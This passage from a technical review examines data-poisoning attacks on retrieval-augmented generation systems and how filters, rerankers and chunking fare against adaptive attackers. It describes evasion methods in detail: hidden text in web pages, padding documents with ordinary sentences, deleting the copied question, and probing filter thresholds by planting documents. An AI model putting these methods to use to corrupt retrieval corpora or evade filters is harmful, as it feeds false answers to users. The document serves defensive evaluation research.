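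A larger k helps much less against documents that explain the disagreement away. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same as k rose from 5 to 30. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested DenialRAG on NQ with k from 1 to 20. Its success rate rose from 87% to 93% on Mistral-7B and stayed between 83% and 90% on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They always included the planted document among the retrieved ones, so these figures measure only its effect on the generator.

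Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger defense that supplies more correct information. On NQ, with one planted document, it cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 69% to 14%. It reduced CorruptRAG's ASR much less, from 97% to 80% for the fixed version and from 95% to 81% for the rewritten one. Correct documents can outweigh a plainly stated false claim, but they are much less effective against a text written to make the generator expect and disregard them.

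### Reworded questions

Users rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker did. *PoisonedRAG* tested rewording as a defense by having GPT-4 write five new versions of each target question and retrieving documents for those instead. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Planted documents still made up 70% to 100% of the top five retrieved documents.

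*Confundo* reports a much larger effect. In its tests, four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, lost 40% to 50% of their success when the wording changed. The paper's own attack, also called Confundo, lost 7%. It trains a small language model to write poisoned text, rewarding text that works for several versions of the question.

The two findings are compatible because the test conditions differed. PoisonedRAG planted five documents in a system that retrieved five. In the *Confundo* tests, the attacker placed one short passage inside a longer document and the generator read only three chunks, so one failed retrieval was enough to defeat the attack. Rewording questions as a defense should therefore work better against a single hidden passage than against several dedicated pages, and better still if the attacker has not prepared for it.

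### Chunking

When a system splits a document into chunks, it can separate the text that gets a planted passage retrieved from the text that misleads the generator. The attacker usually does not know the chunk size or where the splits will fall.

During training, Confundo cuts each draft at a random point and rewards the model that wrote it based on the half that works better, so the finished text tends to survive a cut. The passages average about 31 words. One test used questions about Harry Potter, chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and Llama-3-8B as the generator. Confundo's attack success rate was 88%, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the next best attack. Without the training for real pipelines, Confundo's rate fell to 59%.

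The main tests in *Confundo* somewhat favored the attacker, because the system's encoder, bge-small-en-v1.5, was also one of the three public encoders used in the attacker's training. But retrieval rates stayed close to 100% with retrievers the attacker had not used. The trained model could also write text for new questions, although the ASR on news questions fell from 83% to 74%. An attacker can therefore train the model once and reuse it.

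Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's relevance survives chunking. They divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity:

signal retention = highest score of any chunk / score of the whole document

With 100 poisoned documents on NQ and chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP, the paper's own attack, which was designed to withstand chunking and reranking. A chunk of that size holds only about 20 English words. The false passage in the original PoisonedRAG tests had a target length of 30 words, so together with the question it would usually fit in a chunk of 100 words. Chunking is a greater obstacle when the attacker hides a passage in a long page than when the whole page is short.

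### Reranking

Many systems rescore the retriever's results with a second model, called a reranker. The retriever compares vectors computed separately for the question and each document, while the reranker reads the question and a document together, which is slower but more accurate. The system then typically passes only the few highest-scoring documents to the generator.

Nie and colleagues tested attacks first on a system with only a retriever, then on one that also had chunking and reranking. They used NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with six generators ranging from LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Joint-GCG, one of the earlier attacks in the table, optimises its text for the retriever and generator together.

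| Attack | ASR with a retriever only | ASR with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 84% to 93% | 12% to 17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85% to 94% | 14% to 24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88% to 96% | 27% to 37% |
| CRCP | 90% to 96% | 89% to 96% |

Ordinary engineering seems to stop most poisoning attacks (first three rows), but not those by attackers who have prepared for it (last row). The attacker prepares CRCP's text using a public reranker of the same general type as the system's. Without one, the attacker would need to query the system's own reranker and see its scores, which most outsiders cannot do.

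Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking at the same time, so their table leaves some doubt about how much reranking itself contributes. When they removed the part of CRCP that targets the reranker, its ASR on NQ with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. In the preprint, they call this the largest drop from removing any one part, but their own figures show a larger one, to 43%, without the part that keeps each chunk coherent. The overall pattern may well be right, but the exact figures need to be independently replicated.

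Other tests found smaller effects. When Qian added a reranker to the white-box test of SilentRetrieval, the share of questions with the planted document in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 73.2%, and attack success fell from 57.5% to about 47%. Combining the reranker with hybrid retrieval, which matches words as well as vectors, lowered the top-ten share to 67.3% and attack success to 41.5%. Larger rerankers kept out slightly more planted documents but took longer to run.

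In the *Confundo* tests, reranking had little effect on any of the attacks, and Confundo still reached 78%. The reranker seems to have reordered the retrieved chunks without removing any, so the generator still received the planted text. A reranker that chooses 5 documents out of 50 has many more chances to exclude a planted one.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches a similar conclusion. According to its summary, reranking can greatly weaken earlier attacks, but an attack that slightly alters its text to get past the reranker remains effective, sometimes with only one planted document. A reranker has the same limitation as the retriever because it judges whether a document answers the question, which a clear, well-written false answer also does.

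### Several attackers at once

Published tests nearly always involve one attacker, but a question worth manipulating may attract several. For example, two companies might each want a chatbot to recommend their own product. Chen and colleagues built the PoisonArena benchmark to study this kind of competition.

Success rates measured with one attacker don't carry over directly to cases where attackers compete. Suppose two attackers want different answers to the same questions, and one gets three documents into the top five while the other gets two. In single-attacker tests on NQ, PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% of the time with three poisoned documents and 76% with two. If a reply can endorse only one answer, the two rates can add up to at most 100%, so together they must fall by at least 60 percentage points. The user may still get a false answer whichever attacker succeeds.

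Competition between attackers may also weaken the one-document attacks. The documents planted in CorruptRAG and DenialRAG contain arguments against the correct answer, which the attacker knows in advance, but none against a rival's false answer unless the attacker has predicted that too.

### Starting from a web page

One experiment in *Confundo* starts with a web page instead of a ready-made corpus. The researchers built a homepage for a fictitious academic and added poisoned text, invisible to visitors, to its source code. They presented this as a way for site owners to discourage unauthorised copying. A RAG system answered 40 questions about the person correctly when it used the clean page, but only 2 of them after it copied the poisoned one.

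The conditions strongly favoured the hidden text. The person did not exist, so no other source could contradict the page, and the researchers controlled everything on it. The aim was also easier than in most attacks, because any wrong answer counted as success. The method would probably work less well on a subject that many independent sites cover. It also depends on the system reading parts of a page that people cannot see, so an operator could block this version by indexing only the visible text.

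## Why tests should assume that the defense is known and the obvious checks are running

An attacker who knows that a system ignores hidden text will put the false claim in visible text instead. A test's result therefore depends on whether its attacker knows about the defense.

Tests should assume that attackers know the defense, even though outsiders usually cannot see the users' questions, the corpus or the system prompt. Those details are specific to one company, so learning them does not help an attacker against any other, whereas many companies may use the same published filter. An attacker can run that filter on their own computer and look for a way past it before attacking the target. An attacker who isn't sure which filter a company uses can try to write text that passes several, which is harder but requires no private information.

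Some recent threat models assume that the attacker knows the defense but has limited knowledge of the rest of the system. Kumar and Sahaym's attacker knows the filter but still has to rely on a surrogate encoder. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has read the design of the defense but knows nothing about the retriever or the generator.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

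In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an encryption system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The opposite approach, security through obscurity, relies on attackers not knowing how a system works.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but it should generally be easy to replace after a leak and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. New random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails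 the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A filter's threshold is easy to replace but may also be easy to work out. Suppose suspicion scores run from 0 to 1, and the attacker can calculate a document's score with public software and see whether the system used the document. By planting a document that scores 0.5, the attacker learns which half of the range contains the threshold. A second document, with a score in the middle of that half, narrows it to a quarter of the range, and seven documents in all narrow it to an interval less than 0.01 wide (1/2⁷ ≈ 0.008). The attacker may not need these tests, because some filters set the threshold at a standard percentile of the scores of clean documents, which an attacker can estimate from similar public text.

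| Information | Can the operator replace it after a leak? | Can an attacker work it out? | What a test should assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published filtering method | Only by adopting another method | Yes, by reading the paper | The attacker knows it |
| The threshold | Yes, in minutes | Often, by planting documents and seeing which get through | The attacker knows it at least roughly |
| Weights of a filter trained on private data | Yes, by retraining it | Partly, by training a similar filter | The attacker has a similar filter |
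| Random choices made afresh for each question | Yes, automatically | No | The attacker knows the odds but not the outcome |
| A key for signing approved documents | Yes | Not by asking questions | The attacker does not have it |
| Private documents in the corpus | No | Partly, from answers and the sources shown with them | An outsider has not read them |

A company's contracts may well stay hidden from outsiders, so a test can assume that an outside attacker hasn't read them. But the company can't replace its contracts if they leak, so a defense shouldn't depend on keeping them secret.

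### What defense papers and attack papers may assume

Researchers who propose a defense should not assume that attackers have never heard of it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against attackers who don't know about the defense, and they call success in that test a bare minimum. Running well-known attacks against a new filter isn't enough either, because those attacks were designed and tuned before the filter existed. Researchers should instead ask what could defeat this particular filter, and then try it.

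Few papers on RAG test their defenses on the assumption that the attacker knows the defense and the obvious checks are running. Of the 21 defense evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, only three report a test with the target question removed from the poisoned documents, which is about the simplest change an attacker could make. The filter failed in two of those tests, and the released code for the third cannot run the test its paper describes. Xu and colleagues describe a wider mismatch in which defenses often rely on poisoned text looking unusual, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus.

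A paper that proposes an attack must likewise assume that the defender runs the obvious checks, including those that take almost no compute. One such check looks for the user's question inside each retrieved document. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, it caught every PoisonedRAG document on NQ and blocked 2.5% of the clean ones. For a system that runs this check, PoisonedRAG's 69% success rate with the false passage alone is therefore a better guide than its 97% success rate on NQ with the question included.

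Researchers can't reasonably test an attack against every published defense, and even a simple check can block too many clean documents in some settings. On a financial corpus, searching documents for a copy of the question blocked 30% of clean ones at the default threshold. A sensible minimum set of defenses would include removing duplicates, ignoring invisible text, and checking for copied questions, unnatural wording and unusual lengths, with thresholds that block few clean documents.

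### Defenses that failed against tailored attacks

Researchers learned to test against informed attackers from a series of failures in image recognition. They were studying adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods. Six were significantly less effective than generally believed, even against a general attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

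Carlini and Wagner then tailored an attack to each detector. The basic method searches for a small change that makes the classifier give the attacker's label, and the tailored version adds a penalty for detection. In simplified form, it minimises

size of the change + c × (penalty for the wrong result + penalty for detection)

where c sets how much the penalties count. In one attack, the detection penalty fell to zero once the detector rated the image as more typical than half of the genuine images in its training data.

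All ten detectors failed. One caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it, but the tailored attack succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. Another had worked only because the border pixels in the digit images are almost always zero, while the altered images had small values there. On color photographs, which have no such border, it found no difference between altered and unaltered images. The copied question in PoisonedRAG is a similar by-product of how the test data was built.

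Tailored attacks can also fail because of their own design. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector based on random variation in the network, it still caught 60% of the images. They traced this to how they had combined the two goals, which made the search work badly, and not to any strength of the detector.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference that year disrupted the gradient calculation, so the usual attacks failed even though the classifiers were still vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other one partly.

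By 2020, researchers who proposed defenses were also trying to attack them, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose own papers had included adaptive attacks. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen and concluded that researchers cannot automate this kind of test.

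### The Attacker Moves Second

An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly but can change a text only one word or character at a time, so success against image defenses doesn't guarantee success against language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language model defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. The defenses are meant to stop either jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, or injected instructions.

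The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients, the second trained a language model to write better attacks, and the third searched for attacks by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful texts so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, the team chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

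| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% on MetaSecAlign, 100% on the other two |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, more than 90% on the others |
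| A hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% on MELON, every case on Data Sentinel |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. On one standard set of fixed attacks, for example, the rate was 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. In a direct comparison on some of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in all of them. The human figure counts a case as a success if any participant managed it, so it doesn't mean a typical person would do better than the search.

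These results apply only indirectly to poisoned documents. None of the twelve defenses is meant to catch a false statement in a retrieved document, and such a document may contain no instructions. The search against the separate filters also received each filter's confidence score, which an outside attacker would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the figures between defenses, because the tasks differed. Their evidence best supports the narrower point that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very little evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who adapts.

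### How much effort an adaptive attacker makes

The word "adaptive" covers attackers who make very different amounts of effort, so a paper should state which level it tested.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Reads the specification and avoids what the filter looks for | A description of the defense |
| Optimises the text on a surrogate | A copy or imitation of the filter, and computing time |
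| Queries the filter's decisions | Repeated write access, and a way to see which documents get through |

An attacker can read a defense's specification without special skill or contact with the system, and that can be enough to get past the defense. In a test by Mohanty and colleagues, leaving out a single string helped raise the attack success rate from 1% to 62%. Anyone who can plant a document can do this, so no defense paper has a good reason to skip testing against an attacker who has read the specification.

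An attacker with a surrogate can try thousands of versions of a document without the operator noticing. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by training the defender's model on half of a collection of images and the attacker's model on the other half, then using the attacker's model to prepare altered images. These fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than in the same test without a defense. Attacking RAG may be even easier. If a filter measures perplexity with GPT-2, a public language model, the attacker can run the same model and has to guess only the threshold.

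Querying the filter is more powerful but much slower. Kumar and Sahaym allow their strongest attacker 500 queries per document. On a system that indexes new documents once a night, 500 tests in a row would take more than 16 months, although an attacker could plant several versions at once. The halving method would find the threshold in only a week. The attacker also has to learn which documents reached the generator, which is easy if the system lists its sources.

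A white-box attacker, who has the filter's exact weights, should in theory do at least as well as a black-box attacker. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, Athalye and colleagues therefore take it as a warning sign that the white-box attack is probably not working properly.

### Objections

White-box tests can fairly be criticised for giving attackers knowledge that outsiders never have, but knowing how a filter works is far less than having its weights and the company's data. Not knowing the defense may also hinder an attacker less than this criticism suggests. The defense MELON runs the model once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues broke it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of this method and 95% of the time with full knowledge.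 Model Armor, a Google product whose design is not public, also failed more than 90% of the time, although the attacker in that test could see its confidence scores.

The objection does show that an outsider may not be able to break a defense that a white-box attacker can. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine image defenses against adaptive black-box attackers of different strengths. Tests of a RAG filter should likewise report results for each level of attacker that its threat model allows. Attack papers have to respect that threat model too. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that exceeds the stated limits may be useful research, but it does not break the defense. For example, if a filter claims to handle one poisoned document in five, an attack that plants three shows a limit of the filter but doesn't refute the claim.

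Worst-case tests can tell a good defense from a bad one, because some defenses in the image research held up much better than others. In the tests by Athalye and colleagues, five of the seven defenses that disrupted the gradient fell to 5% accuracy or less under attack. A classifier trained on altered images, a method called adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on small color photographs, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier on unaltered ones. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it works poorly on large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Some other defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only extremely small changes and requires a lot of computing.

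A filter that fails in the worst case can still be worth running. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose a filter lets through 2% of attacks copied from published code and 90% of tailored ones. If 90% of attacks are copied, about 11% of all attacks get through (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90%). But the mix can change quickly, because once someone publishes a tailored attack, others can copy it. If half of all attacks are tailored, 46% get through. Defense papers should therefore report both rates, and an operator should not rely on the lower rate for long.

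The most practical objection to assuming that the defense is known is that secrecy makes attacks harder, even if it doesn't make them impossible. GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string. An attacker with a copy of the filter can run these queries on rented computers, but nobody could run them by planting documents in a live system. A company that keeps its filter secret may prevent attackers from getting that copy.

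Secrecy is fragile protection, however. It does nothing against someone who guesses what the filter looks for. If a former contractor reveals the design, the company has to replace the whole filter instead of changing a key. Secrecy also keeps out people who might have found the flaws before attackers did. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defense and making new defenses easy for others to attack.

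An operator can still benefit from some secrecy with little effort, by keeping thresholds private, changing them from time to time and not telling users which documents the filter rejected. Researchers can measure how much secrecy helps by running the same attack with and without knowledge of the defense, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON, and reporting both results.

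## Filters that judge one document at a time

The simplest filters score each retrieved document separately and block suspicious ones before they reach the generator. They measure properties such as how predictable the wording is, how long the document is or whether it repeats the user's question. An attacker who knows what a filter measures can try to write a document that passes it. The filter is useful against that attacker only if passing it is difficult or makes the document less effective.

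### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, a language model reads it from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a document with the tokens w₁ to wₙ:

perplexity = exp(−[ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] / n)

If the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the last token's probability is 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises to 11.2. The filter blocks documents whose perplexity is above a threshold. An operator might set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean documents, which would block about 1% of them.

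A perplexity filter can catch odd strings of words that an algorithm has chosen to raise a retriever's score. It is much less effective against text from a language model, because language models generate words to which they assign high probability. In the PoisonedRAG attack, GPT-4 writes the false passage and the target question is an ordinary sentence, so neither part looks unusual.

*PoisonedRAG* compared the planted documents with all the clean texts in the corpus. Any score threshold that caught most of the planted documents also blocked a large share of the clean ones. The white-box version of the attack, which alters words to suit the retriever, was only slightly easier to detect. The paper names cl100k_base as the model, but cl100k_base only splits text into tokens and cannot calculate probabilities, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.

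Later tests with GPT-2 support the same conclusion. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared their defense, RAGuard, with a perplexity filter. On NQ, the filter blocked 59% of PoisonedRAG's documents and 70% of the clean ones. On HotpotQA, it blocked 41% and 70%, respectively. The filter was therefore more likely to block clean documents than poisoned ones, perhaps because encyclopedia passages contain many names and numbers that a language model can't predict.

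Kumar and Sahaym set a stricter threshold, which blocked only 0.5% of clean documents on NQ but none of the planted ones. On a medical corpus, their perplexity filter missed only 6.2% of planted documents, but they had written those documents from a fixed template instead of with a language model, and the stilted wording made them easy to detect. A perplexity filter's good results may therefore depend more on how researchers wrote the poisoned text than on the quality of the filter.

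### Duplicates, copied questions and length

An attacker who plants several documents for one question may repeat the same text. A duplicate filter removes documents that have the same hash, a short code that is identical for identical texts. *PoisonedRAG* reports that this filter did not change the attack success rate on any of the three collections tested. GPT-4 had written each false passage separately, so no two were identical.

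Kumar and Sahaym also tried removing near-duplicates, which are documents with very similar vectors. On NQ, this caught about 32% of the planted documents when they contained the target question but only 1% when they didn't. Most of the similarity the filter detected seems to have come from the copied question.

A more direct check searches each document for the question itself, after putting both in lower case and stripping the punctuation. It has to search the whole document, because PoisonedRAG works about as well with the question at the end (success rates of 96%, 96% and 94% on the three collections). An attacker can avoid the check by leaving the question out.

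Length can also reveal planted text. PoisonedRAG's documents on NQ have about 37 words. Similar planted documents in the medical corpus have about 42 words, which makes them shorter than nearly all the clean documents there. A filter that measured only length caught every planted document in the medical corpus without blocking a clean one.

On NQ, the same kind of filter caught no planted documents, even though its AUROC was 0.806. The typical clean document has 81 words, so planted documents are shorter than most, which explains the fairly high AUROC. But the shortest 5% of clean documents have eight words or fewer, so a threshold that blocks few clean documents has to be near eight words, far below the length of the planted ones.

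### RAGuard

RAGuard combines perplexity with similarity to the question. It retrieves three times as many documents as the generator will read (15 if k = 5), filters them and passes on the best five that remain. For each document, it splits the text into two halves and calculates the logarithm of the perplexity of each, here called a and b. It then applies three tests:

- Perplexity gap: a − b is unusually high or low compared with ordinary documents.
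- Maximum perplexity: the larger of a and b is unusually high.
- Question similarity: the document's vector is unusually close to the question's.

Suppose a document opens with a string of odd words, followed by a fluent false passage, so that a = 6.1 and b = 3.2. The document's average is about 4.7, which might pass an ordinary perplexity filter. A filter that checks the gap between a and b (2.9) or the maximum (6.1) could still flag it.

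Cheng and colleagues set the limits from a random sample of 1,000 texts in the corpus. Each limit cuts off the most extreme 2.5% of the sample, and the gap test has both an upper and a lower limit. RAGuard removes a document that fails any test, so the tests together should block at most about 10% of ordinary documents.

Setting limits this way makes little sense for question similarity. On NQ, about 67,000 of the 2.7 million texts would be closer to a given question than 97.5% of a random sample. The retriever returns the closest 15, so nearly all 15 would fail the test. Cheng and colleagues report that the similarity test alone blocked only 4.7% of clean texts, so their software probably sets this limit differently.

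In its developers' tests, RAGuard, which combines a similarity test with two perplexity tests, missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's documents on NQ, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. It wrongly blocked 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9% of the clean documents on the same datasets. The similarity test alone missed 30.5%, 79.8% and 50.2% of the poisoned documents, and the two perplexity tests alone missed 10.7%, 35.0% and 29.5%.

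The false-positive rates are harder to believe. Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard blocked 40% of clean texts on NQ when it used only the gap and similarity tests, but 2.8% when it also used the maximum test. Adding a test can't reduce the number of texts blocked, so the two figures can't both be right unless the limits or the way of measuring changed between the two runs.

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee, which offers little reassurance. It treats the share of poisoned texts in the corpus as their share of the retrieved ones, although retrieval is what lets a handful of planted documents fill the top five. Even if that were correct, the formula as printed never guarantees more than about 3% accuracy when k = 5. With x as the probability that a retrieved text is poisoned and gets past all three tests, the guaranteed accuracy is

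1 − exp(−k × x × (½ − x)² / 3)

This is largest at x = 1/6, where it equals 1 − exp(−5/162), or 3%. The case for RAGuard therefore rests on the experiments.

### Measuring how researchers built the poisoned documents

If every planted document in a test contains the target question, a filter can get a perfect score just by checking for the question. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym proposed two measures for detecting such shortcuts before running a filter.

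Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include their target question word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Length overlap is the share whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents. On NQ, that range is 8 to 195 words, so a poisoned document of 37 words counts as overlapping.

They calculated both measures for PoisonedRAG documents in four corpora. The spread in the table is the 95th percentile of clean document length divided by the 5th.

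| Corpus | Clean documents | Words in most planted documents | Spread of clean lengths | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (NQ) | 24,295 | 33–43 | 24.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical abstracts | 21,000 | 37–50 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial reports | 24,991 | 38–57 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal contracts | 33,530 | 41–183 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the legal corpus, the lengths of planted and clean documents don't overlap because every clean chunk has exactly 150 words. In the medical and legal corpora, a filter could therefore recognise planted documents by the copied question, their length or both.

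Kumar and Sahaym ran ten defenses on the same retrieved documents, using MiniLM-L6 as the retriever and k = 10. Three of the ten were their own filter at different thresholds. This filter is a small neural network whose inputs include a document's length and how much of the question the document repeats. Another three, including TrustRAG and RAGDefender, compare the retrieved documents with one another.

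The experiments were small. Each corpus had 100 target questions, with 40 for training, 20 for setting thresholds and 40 for the final test. With five planted documents per question, each result for PoisonedRAG is based on about 200 planted documents, and the five for one question tend to resemble each other. The corpora were about a hundredth the size of those in most research on these attacks, and the system had no reranker.

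### Removing the copied question

In the main experiment, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's documents for NQ and deleted only the target question from the start of each. Only this corpus had text from the original attack, so it gives the best evidence in the study. DRS, a filter in the table below, looks for documents whose vectors differ from clean ones in unusual directions. The last two rows are simple checks for comparison.

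| Filter | AUROC: question included / removed | Miss rate: included / removed | False-positive rate: included / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, re-implemented | 0.953 / 0.758 | 19.1% / 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 0.773 / 0.729 | 100% / 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| DRS | 0.539 / 0.450 | 85.4% / 93.0% | 15.4% / 16.4% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter | 1.000 / 0.990 | 1.5% / 11.8% | 1.0% / 1.4% |
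| Copied question only | 1.000 / 0.718 | 0% / 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |
| Length only | 0.806 / 0.864 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Without the copied question, the share of planted documents that RAGuard caught fell from about four in five to about one in four. The copied question probably helps RAGuard by bringing the document's vector closer to the user's question and by making the first half of the text different from the second. Kumar and Sahaym did not measure these effects separately.

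A more basic weakness of RAGuard's similarity test is that a planted document only has to outscore the fifth-best honest document to get into the top five. If the fifth-best scores 0.80 and the best scores 0.96, a planted document that scores 0.90 gets in without standing out.

The exact miss rates apply only to Kumar and Sahaym's version of RAGuard, which they wrote because they found no public code. They set its limits using at most 200 clean retrieved documents instead of 1,000 random ones. Their version missed 19.1% even with the question included, compared with 3.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Cheng and colleagues say they focus on the white-box attack, whose altered words may be easier to detect with perplexity tests. The fall in performance is still large enough to suggest that RAGuard relies heavily on the copied question.

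Kumar and Sahaym's own filter held up much better on NQ, but they attribute this mainly to length rather than an ability to recognise false content. Removing the question raised the filter's miss rate by 42 percentage points on the financial corpus, but by less than one point on the medical corpus.

### Changing the length

For the medical corpus, where length was such a strong clue, Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted documents until their lengths matched those of the clean ones, keeping the target question and the false claim. Padding with ordinary medical sentences changes a document's content as well as its length, so they also tried the same sentences with the words shuffled, and then made-up words. The table shows the miss rates.

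| Filter | No padding | Ordinary sentences | Shuffled words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGuard, re-implemented | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DRS | 70.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| Length only | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Copied question only | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

With ordinary sentences as padding, perplexity and RAGuard appear to depend on length. The shuffled words show that they don't. Perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens in a document, so the padding can dominate the score. Suppose a planted document has 40 tokens with an average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability) of 4.0, and the filter blocks anything above 3.5. If the attacker adds 120 tokens:

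- Ordinary sentences with an average of 3.0 lower the document's average to 3.25, and the filter admits it.
- Shuffled words with an average of 7.0 raise it to 6.25, and the filter blocks it.

Both versions have the same length, so length cannot explain the different results. Kumar and Sahaym presented the perplexity filter's failure as a main finding in an earlier draft but withdrew that claim after this test. An attacker would choose ordinary sentences, so padding is still a real threat to a perplexity filter.

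Their own filter failed with all three kinds of padding, so length was the likely cause. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious and long ones as safe. When they removed the length feature and retrained the filter, its miss rate fell to 20.4% for padding made of ordinary sentences and 2.6% for padding made of shuffled words.

The failure also depended on the type of model. Gradient-boosted trees trained on the same features caught every padded document, evidently because they made better use of the copied question that those documents still contained.

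### A wrong threshold and a lost signal

A filter can fail because its threshold is wrong or because its scores no longer separate planted documents from clean ones. The miss rate alone does not show which. With shuffled padding, Kumar and Sahaym's filter missed 98.6% of planted documents, but its AUROC was still 0.953, so the threshold was the main problem.

An operator can partly fix this by moving the threshold. The filter was blocking no clean documents, so it could be made stricter. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would have missed 32.1% of attack documents with shuffled padding and 57.0% with ordinary sentences. Kumar and Sahaym also tried a more cautious adjustment based only on the scores of clean documents, which an operator could make without seeing an attack first. With ordinary sentences as padding, it lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate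 by 1.5 percentage points.

No threshold helps when a filter's score no longer separates planted documents from clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question and padded the medical documents, their filter missed all the planted documents that the system retrieved. Its AUROC was 0.503, about the same as guessing, and the cautious adjustment lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 percentage points.

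RAGuard failed on NQ mostly because it lost the signal it relied on. After Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question, a threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents would have missed 79.6% of the planted ones, slightly more than the original threshold missed. A stricter threshold would catch more planted documents but would also block more of the documents that the generator needs.

The two measures of a poison set give some, but unreliable, warning of which filters will fail. They pointed in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and filter. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the measures predict whether filters in general will look nearly perfect on a corpus, and four corpora are too few to confirm this.

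### Attackers who prepare for the filter

Deleting a question or adding padding takes little effort. Kumar and Sahaym also tested their filter on NQ against a more determined attacker, who changes the relevant fact in a genuine passage so that the planted document has the style and length of a clean one. The attacker then replaces individual words and checks whether the filter admits each new version, using up to 500 queries per document.

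The filter admitted 97.7% of the resulting documents that the retriever returned. The changes to the text kept some documents from being retrieved, so about 85% of all the planted documents reached the generator. The re-implemented RAGuard admitted 89.7% of the retrieved documents, even though the attacker had not tuned them against it. The perplexity filter admitted every retrieved document.

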